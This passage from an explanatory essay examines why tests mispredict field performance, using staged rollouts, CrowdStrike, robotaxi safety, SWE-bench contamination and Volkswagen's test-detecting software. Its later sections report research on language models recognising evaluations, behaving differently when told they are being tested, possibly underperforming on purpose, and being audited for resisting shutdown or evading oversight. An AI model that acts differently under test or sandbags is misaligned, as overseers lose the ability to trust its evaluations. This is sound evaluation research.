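| Fault strikes one user in | Chance of seeing it among the first 10,000 | Expected cases among the first 10,000 | Expected cases if all million users get it at once |
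|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 | 100 |
| 50,000 | 18% | 0.2 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 1 |

The small release reveals the fault that would have done the most damage, and harms a hundredth as many people as the full release would have. It will probably miss the fault that affects one user in 50,000, but that fault would harm about 20 people in the full release, compared with a thousand for the common one.

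The firm can also use the rule of three to judge how fast it can safely expand a release. If it doubles the total after n clean uses, it adds n more and should expect at most about three failures among them, whether it is going from a hundred users to two hundred or from half a million to a million. If it multiplies the total by ten, it should expect at most about 27 failures, and if it goes straight from 1% of its users to all of them, at most about 297. Seven doublings would also take it from 1% to all users. Each clean stage therefore justifies a somewhat larger one, and the main drawback of expanding gradually is the delay.

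Staged testing can be slow, because each stage has to last as long as the harm takes to appear. A three-day stage would have missed the AstraZeneca syndrome no matter how many people it included. The first users also have to resemble the later ones. A firm that starts with its own staff, or with volunteers who enjoy new software, may not sample the old computers and unusual settings on which the fault depends, in which case those conditions have a test share of zero in the gap formula.

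The firm also has to decide in advance what result will halt the release. For a severe and unmistakable harm, one case may be enough. For a common nuisance, such as an app crash, the firm needs to know the usual rate and how much it varies by chance. Suppose 0.5% of users normally see a crash in a given week. Among 10,000 users, the firm should expect about 50 to see one, with a standard deviation of about 7. If it halts the release when 67 or more do, it will halt a version with the normal crash rate about 1% of the time, almost always catch a version that doubles the rate, and catch a 20% rise only about one time in five. To catch that rise four times in five with the same false-alarm rate, it would need about 53,000 users, more than 5% of its total.

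Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. A firm that applied the same rule to a fresh group of users every day for twenty days would have about one chance in five of halting a good version at some point, so it has to set a higher threshold or accept some needless delays. The rule also depends on data that the fault itself can block. A computer that crashes on starting cannot send an error report, so engineers have to treat a lack of data from it as a warning. A halt helps only users who have not yet received the new version, unless the firm can also undo the update for those who have.

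### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New program code went through extensive tests and a staged release, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. "Rapid Response Content", data specifying what suspicious behaviour the existing code should look for, went to all customers at once to protect them quickly against new attacks.

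At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty file of this second kind. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed by then. Many could not restart until someone repaired them by hand. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

The company's fuller report, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), explains the fault. The new type of data had 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. Earlier files of that type had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. The July file required a specific value there, and the program read past the end of its memory. The company's automatic checker should have rejected the file, but an error in the checker let it through.

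CrowdStrike's review lists its reasons for releasing the file: a stress test in March, trust in the checker, and the success of earlier files of the same type. There had been four, and each had gone to a very large number of computers. That looks like an enormous record of safe use, but all those computers had run the same few files, and a mistake in a file would have hit nearly all of them together. The unit of exposure that mattered was the file, and four clean files leave a 95% upper bound of about 53% on the chance that the next one is faulty. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few trials; the exact bound is the rate at which four clean files in a row would happen 5% of the time.)

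A first stage of a few hundred computers would almost certainly have exposed the fault, because it crashed practically every Windows machine that ran a recent version of the software and loaded the file. There is little reason to doubt these findings, since they count against the company that published them. The company said afterwards that it would release such files in stages, starting with a small group, and give customers more control over when they received them.

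### How many miles make a car safe

Self-driving cars pose a harder problem, because the failure that matters most is one that human drivers already keep very rare. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive before statistics could show they were safe. American drivers in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles, so a car with the same record gets through a given mile without a death with probability R = 0.9999999891. Here 1 − Rⁿ is the confidence C that n miles without a death would justify, and solving for n gives

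$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles of driving without a death. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This distance is a minimum, since it allows for no deaths and shows only that the cars are no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock then asked how far the fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence. The relative uncertainty of a count is inversely proportional to its square root, so the fleet would have to be involved in about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

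To show that the cars are better than people takes longer still. Write λ₀ for the human death rate per mile and λ for the cars' rate. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, the distance is

$$n=\lambda\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda}\right)^2$$

If the cars are 20% safer, λ is 0.872 per 100 million miles and n is about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, the cars would be involved in about 99 deaths and human drivers in about 124, and the test has to be able to detect that difference. If the cars were only 5% safer, the required distance would be 215 billion miles.

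| Miles of driving needed to show, with 95% confidence, that | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rate is no higher than this, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| the rate is 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

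Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. They wanted simulation and other methods alongside road tests, and limited pilot programmes as a step between testing and general use. They also noted that the benchmark changes, since the death rate for human drivers fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. The project is now Waymo, a separate company that runs robotaxis in American cities. According to its safety page, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum for deaths and well past their distances for injuries. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, Waymo counts 82% fewer crashes in which anyone was injured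 and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The 95% figure rests on few events, since Waymo's cars had about three such crashes and human drivers would have been expected to have about 58.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that companies must file with federal regulators, and calculates the human rates from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties. It leaves freeways out of both. It then reweights the human rate by where its cars actually drive, because crashes are more frequent in dense parts of a city. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, reasoning that police never hear of about a third of them. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers. It cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are yearly averages, although it acknowledges that crashes are more frequent late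 at night. Waymo's employees have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and the company releases the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

An independent study also found fewer crashes, but a smaller reduction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. It found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). By chance, the count could easily have been 50 or 80, which would make the reduction about 75% or 60%. The rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the cars drove few miles. The researchers' judgement of what a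 person would report could shift these numbers more than chance does. IIHS also warned that the federal reporting system is inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, since companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage.

Critics accept much of the arithmetic but dispute what it covers. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects their objections. Henry Liu, who runs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, said Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less, so comparing them with ordinary human driving is unfair. Waymo's benchmark partly answers this objection because it uses human crashes on similar roads, but the result applies only to those roads.

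Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, noted that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven without a passenger, so there is often nobody in the car to hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have fallen by 82% as well. This is good evidence about how often its cars crash, but it doesn't help much in estimating how badly passengers would be hurt. Liu suspects that robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts.

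Liu and Koopman also object to pooling miles across software versions. Koopman said that companies should reset the count after a major update, because a bad update could make the cars dangerous overnight. Waymo replies that splitting the miles reduces what the statistics can show, and both points are right. Suppose a new version drives 10 million miles without a serious crash. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.3 serious crashes per million miles. Waymo's human benchmark is 0.21, so the version would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that its rate was lower than that of human drivers. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week, so a version in service for a few weeks could reach that distance. No single version will come close to the distance needed to show the same for deaths alone.

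Missy Cummings of George Mason University objected that outsiders do not know how often Waymo's remote staff help its cars in difficult situations. Waymo pointed to an outside audit that found the remote assistance programme in line with industry practice. The audit does not answer her objection, because the safety record reflects the cars and the remote staff together, and it may not carry over to a larger fleet with fewer staff per car.

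The question remains open for deaths. Zipper reported that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that this is a higher rate than the American average of one death in about 80 million miles. But with only two crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% of the American average to about four and a half times it. The comparison is also uneven, because the national figure counts each death once against the mileage of every vehicle in the crash, while Waymo's figure counts any fatal crash involving one of its cars. Waymo itself says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately, and Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take around two billion.

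Impact NYC also claimed, in a report that Miller quotes and disputes, that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and hire cars but a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death. On Waymo's June figures, its rate of these serious crashes was about one per 100 million miles, roughly the rate of deaths alone in ordinary American driving. For the claim to be true, the taxis and hire cars would have needed an even lower rate for serious injuries and deaths combined, which is hard to believe unless the report counted them differently.

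The 271 million miles exclude freeways, where a fault appeared after Waymo opened its freeway service to passengers in 2025. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 because they had failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps. It had already paused freeway rides. In November, three of its taxis drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. The state barred Waymo from freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard" and noting that the new incidents came after the company's corrections.

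These events don't contradict the crash figures, which cover other roads and count collisions. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit at the Burlingame site. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cited the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, in which Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes the company's expansion as a sequence of closed-course trials and phased road tests. The freeway stage worked in one sense, since it exposed the fault before anyone was injured. But three cars making the same mistake at the same place are closer to one failure than to three, as with CrowdStrike's computers. Miles driven by cars that share their software are therefore weaker evidence than the same miles driven by people who make their own mistakes.

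### Software too reliable to test

Some software has to be far more reliable than a car. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered systems such as flight controls, for which aviation rules allow no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show that a system meets this limit. A thousand computers running side by side would still need about 340 years.

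Butler and Finelli argued that software can have a failure rate, even though it does not wear out and always responds the same way to the same inputs, because those inputs arrive unpredictably. A program with a hidden error fails when it receives a combination of inputs that triggers the error, and its failure rate is how often that happens in use.

Two shortcuts looked promising, but neither avoids the need for very long testing. In the first, engineers record how the failure rate falls as they fix errors and extend the curve downwards. To reach extremely low rates, they would first have to observe the program for an impossibly long time. In the second, several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in 10,000 uses, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million. But when John Knight and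 Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986, with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. If even one in a hundred of a version's failures were shared, the voting system would fail about once in a million uses, more than thirty times as often as it would if failures were independent. To show that shared failures are rare enough, testers would need as much testing as before.

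Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, but they asked what happens if testers start with some evidence. They used Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as results come in. An observer who knows nothing beforehand and sees t hours without a failure should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at about 50%. To give even odds to a million failure-free hours after a thousand hours of testing, the observer would have to start out giving even odds to 999,000, so the test would add almost nothing.

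Real prior evidence may come from mathematical proof that the program matches its specification, from the record of earlier products by the same team, or from the simplicity of the design. Littlewood and Strigini thought each could add some confidence but none could fill a gap of that size. A proof doesn't show that the specification was right, and an earlier product's record is limited by how long people have used it.

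The same reasoning applies to cars, with less extreme numbers. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, someone who worked on a later reanalysis of Kalra and Paddock's problem objects that their calculation ignores everything about a car except its miles without an accident. Nobody would build a self-driving car without many precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify.

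The right conclusion to draw from a test can depend heavily on a person's prior belief. Suppose a new car has either half the human death rate or twice it, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. That result is about five times as probable for the safer car (a likelihood ratio of five). An engineer who was 90% sure beforehand that the car was the safer kind should now be about 98% sure, while a sceptic who had put the chance at 10% should raise it only to about 36%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same miles, and they will keep disagreeing until there are many more miles or one persuades the other about the evidence from before the drive. According to the mailing-list message, strong claims remain hard to prove even with such earlier evidence. Forecasters of language models face the same limit when they estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in any test of practical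 size.

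## Systems fitted to the test and systems that recognise it

### The luck of the winner

Prior belief also matters when testers pick one candidate out of many. The candidate with the best score is usually both good and lucky, so it tends to score lower when tested again. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it happens even when the test is fair and its conditions match the field exactly.

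Suppose the candidates' true values are spread around an average m with standard deviation τ, and the test adds a random error with standard deviation σ. If both follow the bell curve, a candidate that scores x has an expected true value of

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-m)$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. With m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, real differences and error contribute equally, so the fraction is one half. A candidate that scores 2 then has an expected true value of 1. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls a score towards the average.

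If testers choose the best of ten such candidates, they should expect a winning score of about 2.2 and a true value of about 1.1. With a hundred candidates, the figures are about 3.5 and 1.8. Trying more candidates therefore produces a better winner, but also a larger gap between its score and its true value. Shrinkage can change which candidate to choose. A candidate that scores 1.5 on a test with half the error (σ = 0.5) has an expected true value of 1.2, which beats the candidate that scored 2 on the noisier test. But the formula corrects only for chance, so if the test overstates every candidate's performance, the adjusted figure will still be too high.

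Minyong Lee and Milan Shen studied the effect at Airbnb in *Winner's Curse* (2018). A website tries many small changes on random groups of users, launches those with a statistically significant gain, and adds up the gains to report what the work achieved. On average that sum is too high. Suppose a change has a true effect a, the experiment measures it with standard error σ, and the firm launches it if the measured gain exceeds 1.96σ. Averaged over all the times the change might pass or fail, it inflates the reported total by

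$$\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(1.96-\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Changes close to the threshold cause most of the excess. One whose true effect equals a single standard error passes only about 17% of the time, and when it passes, its measured gain averages about 2.5 times the real one.

Airbnb could check the sum of its launched changes' estimated effects against a holdout group, users who received none of those changes. Comparing this group with everyone else measures the combined effect. The plain sum overstated that effect, and Lee and Shen's correction brought it closer. The comparison also reflects any interference between changes and any fading of their appeal, so luck may not explain the whole difference.

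The winner's curse is worse where few ideas work. Ron Kohavi, Alex Deng and Lukas Vermeer report in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (2022) that about 8% of experiments on Airbnb's search succeed. If 8% of changes are real improvements and each experiment has an 80% chance of detecting one, about a quarter of the statistically significant gains will come from changes that do nothing.

Drug developers face the same problem when they choose which compounds to take from phase 2 into phase 3. In 2005 Mohammad Zia and colleagues compared 43 phase 3 trials of cancer chemotherapy with earlier phase 2 trials of identical regimens. The response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrank, was lower in phase 3 in 81% of the pairs, and about 13 percentage points lower on average. Without selection or a change in conditions, about half of the phase 3 results should have been lower. Selection probably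 explains much of the shortfall, but some of it may come from differences in the patients, since small phase 2 trials often run at specialist hospitals that can choose fitter patients.

In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration described 22 products whose phase 3 trials had contradicted promising phase 2 results. Effectiveness was the problem in 14 cases, safety in one and both in seven. The agency chose these cases as examples, so they don't show how often such contradictions happen.

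The usual remedy is to use one set of results for selection and another for measurement. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's first open-weight model, gives a small example. Reflection AI wanted to know how well a monitor could detect that a planted hint had changed the model's answer, so it needed questions on which hints had an effect. For each question, it sampled 30 responses with the hint and 30 without, used 18 of each to decide whether to keep the question, and scored the monitor on the other 12 of each. If it had scored the monitor on the same 18, chance would have exaggerated the hint's effect on some of the questions it kept, and the monitor would have seemed to miss changes that had never occurred.

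### Training on the test

Testing on a fresh sample shows whether a score was due to luck, but it doesn't help when the system has adapted to the test. A developer who knows the questions can, on purpose or by accident, raise the score more than the ability it should measure, and the score will still be inflated whenever anyone repeats the test.

SWE-bench Verified, a well-documented case, consists of 500 programming problems taken from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a report of a fault, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 after people had checked the problems, and developers soon quoted scores on it with nearly every major release. OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). The best score had risen only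 from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

OpenAI staff audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the 27.6% of the set that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is 'contaminated' by broken tests* (2026) reports that 35.5% had tests requiring function names that the problem never mentioned, and 18.8% had tests for unrelated features. The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions in training, and some models reproduced the original fixes exactly. Moen's *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed* (2026) lists GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash among the affected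 models. The fixes were public, so a developer could train on them without intending to.

The two faults push scores in opposite directions, and together they distort the top of the scale most. The audit implies at least 82 flawed problems out of 500. A model that had never seen the solutions, solved every problem properly and failed wherever the tests were flawed would score about 84%. The best models were already at 81%. To go much higher, a model would have to guess names that nobody had given it or remember them from training, so further gains increasingly measured exposure to the benchmark. (The 84% is a rough ceiling, because a flawed test does not reject every correct solution.)

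OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, whose problems come from a wider range of code under licences that discourage developers from training on it. Whale Alert reported that models with about 70% on Verified scored about 23% on the public part of Pro. That drop can't be used to measure contamination, because the new problems are also different and may well be harder. Isolating the effect would require comparing scores on the old problems with scores on new ones that are equally hard. OpenAI's conclusion is still credible, partly because the company had created the benchmark it was abandoning. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark independently, also labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

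### Volkswagen's two calibrations

Contamination raises a system's score without enabling it to detect a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars could. American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen engineers wrote engine software that compared the steering position, speed, running time and air pressure with that schedule. When they matched, the software ran the pollution controls fully. Otherwise it switched to what the regulators later called the "road calibration", which cut back the controls and let out far more nitrogen oxides.

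The people who exposed this fraud found it by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, believed that diesel cars sold in America were cleaner than those sold in Europe, and wanted measurements to show European regulators that cleaner cars were possible. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in the back of three diesel cars and drove them through Californian cities, on motorways and up hills. They also drove one to Seattle and back.

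The university's report of May 2014 found that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had passed tests in a Californian regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, except on rural uphill stretches.

The Jetta and Passat met the limit in the laboratory, which ruled out a broken car. The BMW's results made faulty equipment or an impossible standard unlikely. Road measurements are much less precise than laboratory ones because traffic, weather and the driver vary, but that variation does not produce a 35-fold difference. Repeating the laboratory test would never have revealed the fault, because every repetition contained the cues the software used to detect a test.

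The finding did not prove that the software was recognising the test, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars in December 2014 for a software update, but the regulators still found excess emissions when they retested them. In September 2015, after the regulators threatened not to approve the next year's models, the company admitted that the software recognised the test. About 480,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide had the software. Since 2017 the European Union has required road measurements as well as laboratory ones before it approves a new type of car.

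### Whether AI models can tell a test from use

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the test detection into the software. Language models may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because their training data include many examples of tests and much discussion of how people test AI. Researchers call this ability or tendency "evaluation awareness".

Researchers usually measure a model's ability to recognise tests by showing it a finished conversation and asking whether it came from a test. Joe Needham and colleagues did this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They reported AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.83, compared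 with 0.92 for the human baseline. In tasks where the model used tools over many steps, the best score was 0.95.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 newer transcripts. Their 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families tested. Needham's team put the same five questions to every model, but *EvalDetectBench* found that the best wording differs between models and that a fixed set can lower a model's score by up to 0.08. Scores also depend on the source of the real conversations. All six models in one comparison rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so a benchmark that mixes conversations from several developers partly measures which model wrote them.

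Even a single model can give conflicting answers about whether the same transcript is a test. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about conversations from two sets of realistic work tasks. It almost never classed a conversation as a test when asked about the conversation's motivation, but did so about nine times in ten when asked where the conversation had come from. Both answers are defensible, since a test can consist of real work.

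OpenAI researchers obtained a much sharper separation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which compared GPT-5.2's conversations in standard tests with its real conversations in ChatGPT. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for "metagaming", the paper's term for reasoning about how it is being overseen or scored.

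| Measure for GPT-5.2 | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test (alignment tests only) | 1.20–26.8% | 0.018% |

Most of the real conversations that the detector flagged by mistake seemed to involve users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. Converting the detector's two rates into an AUROC would give about 0.97, far above the 0.78 to 0.83 that OpenAI's models reached in Li and colleagues' study. Differences between the two sets of transcripts probably explain the gap. OpenAI's tests had obvious marks, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file named solution.py, while Li and colleagues drew many of their real conversations from programming sessions, which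 can look like coding tests. How well models recognise tests depends on both the tests and the everyday use they are compared with, so no single number describes it.

The remedy Williams and colleagues studied is to replay real conversations and have the unreleased model write the next reply. On all three measures, the rates in the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic.

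The gap formula can be applied to the detector's figures by treating "looks like a test" as a condition that covers nearly all of the test and about 5% of use. In an invented example where a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 conversations that look like tests and one in 100 of the others, the test rate would be about 0.1% and the field rate about 0.95%. Reweighting would barely help, because at most about 1% of the test transcripts look like real use, and any estimate from them would be very uncertain. If the model behaved the same in both conditions, recognising the test would not distort the forecast.

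*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) objects to asking models about transcripts afterwards, because a model that can classify a transcript when asked may not have noticed anything while producing it. Li and colleagues accept this objection and treat their scores as an upper bound, reasoning that a model that fails when asked directly is unlikely to succeed unprompted. The bound also depends on the model answering honestly, which nobody has tested.

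Another method is to count how often models write, unprompted, that they are being tested, and the rates vary widely. The forum review *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports a rate of 10–15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits, against 1–3% for earlier models. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the same model's rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. The audits and the training checks used different scenarios, so the figures don't contradict each other, but neither is a general rate for the model.

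Reflection AI checked its safety tests for Beam by having a monitor search the model's reasoning and answers for remarks such as that it was in a testing environment. The monitor did this for both the company's tests and what the report calls deployment traffic. Beam had no record of public use, so that traffic came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Beam mentioned testing about as often in the safety tests as in WildChat, and much less often than a rival model, Inkling 1T, did. The exception was deliberate attempts to break the model's safeguards, where Beam sometimes remarked that the user was trying to break them. Such remarks would also be correct and useful in real use.

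The comparison suggests that most of Beam's safety tests do not look unusually artificial to it. The comparison can't show that Beam fails to recognise them, and Reflection AI says that a lack of remarks is not evidence of a lack of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) supports that caution. It examined six open-weight models for a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones. In every model, at least one layer separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's written responses, and the strength of the internal pattern hardly predicted which responses would mention a test.

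It is unclear what such an internal pattern represents, because benchmarks tend to have a standard layout and ordinary requests don't. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied layout and purpose separately and found that the detectors responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout of benchmarks. They stopped working on free-form prompts, whatever the style. This weakens the claim that models represent the idea of being tested. But test results could still be poor forecasts if models respond to layout rather than to being tested. Volkswagen's software did not represent the idea of a test either, and it responded to cues that were common in the laboratory and rare on the road.

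### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Showing that models act differently because they recognise a test is harder than showing that they can recognise one. The clearest demonstrations are artificial. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints, which are harmless labels in Python code, only when it appeared to be under evaluation. Because the researchers knew what the model did in each case, they could check their methods of detecting the difference. The experiment shows that a model can behave this way, but because the researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, it does not show how often ordinary training produces it.

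In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) studied how ordinary models respond when told that they are being tested. Twenty models from 13 developers played a national leader and rated, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war. Each scenario described five things as low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it, for a total of 12,800 judgments.

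Average willingness to start a war fell from 20.72 without the sentence to 7.29 with it, a drop of 13.43 points (95% confidence interval 10.65 to 16.20). Willingness fell in all 20 models, by amounts ranging from 5.41 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 26.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The effect was too uneven to cancel out when comparing models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was more willing than average without the sentence, at 26.83, but its score of 0.06 with the sentence would have ranked it among the most peaceful models in the study.

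The sentence also changed which factors most affected the ratings. Without it, the probability of success had the largest effect for 17 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 and success for eight. But when Chupilkin adjusted for the narrower range of ratings with the sentence included, the average weight of civilian victims rose only slightly, well within chance, while success and domestic support, which are reasons for going to war, both lost weight. Military victims and economic cost lost weight too.

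Chupilkin says that none of this establishes deception, and the design supports him. The added sentence announces a test and also states what the test is looking for, so a model that took it as an instruction to respect human values would behave the same way as a deceptive one. Separating the two explanations would require one version that mentions the values but no test, and another that mentions a test but no values. The experiment shows that a model's answers can depend heavily on an open announcement. Most tests don't include one, and the subtler cues they do contain could have a much smaller effect.

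*Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers about 32,000 runs of six models. Features that made a prompt look like a test predicted changes in how often models refused requests, and did so more reliably than anything the models wrote about being tested. Inserting individual clauses had no effect that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The evidence is correlational and was posted without review. Prompts that look like tests may also differ from ordinary ones in how dangerous or contrived the request is, and a model could reasonably refuse for those reasons.

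Researchers can get better evidence of cause and effect in open-weight models by altering the internal activity associated with tests and observing the output. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises 2025 experiments by Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem in which this changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the direction differed between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise found that how well open models detect a test is only weakly related to whether they behave differently in one, although it studied the change in behaviour closely in only one model. A high detection score is therefore a poor guide to how far a model's test results will mislead.

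Li and colleagues note that a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It might also deliberately underperform on a capability test. A tester who knows only that a model recognised the test cannot tell whether the measured rate is too low or too high, and so cannot assume that the result is a best case.

A model's written reasoning gives some indication of which results may have been affected by its recognising the test. Williams and colleagues had monitors judge whether GPT-5.2's remarks about being tested had influenced its later actions, and found such influence more often in traditional alignment tests than in replayed conversations. These judgments depend on the reasoning accurately describing how the model reached its decision. In Reflection AI's alignment audits of Beam, another model set up opportunities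 for Beam to resist shutdown or evade oversight, and Reflection AI discarded every audit that the judge rated as evaluation-aware. This removes the most obviously affected cases but keeps any in which Beam recognised the scenario and wrote nothing about it.

Sometimes a system recognises so many tests that too few usable cases remain. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment, because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

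## What changes when ordinary users take over

A test can measure a system accurately and still be a poor predictor of what people will achieve with it. In ordinary use, a person has to describe the problem to the system, judge the output and act on it. Weapons testers at least include an operator, even if an expert one. Most AI benchmarks have no user. A researcher gives the model a complete, carefully worded problem and scores the answer.

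The model's score therefore does not measure the result a person gets with its help. Judging whether the tool is useful also requires knowing the result the same person would get without it. Researchers call the difference between the assisted and unassisted results "uplift", and it can be zero even when the model scores 95% alone.

### Patients and chatbots

In an Oxford-led randomised trial by Bean and colleagues (2025), 1,298 members of the public worked on medical scenarios, some with a chatbot and a control group without AI. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the language models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios when tested alone, but participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that the participants with a chatbot did no better than the control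 group.

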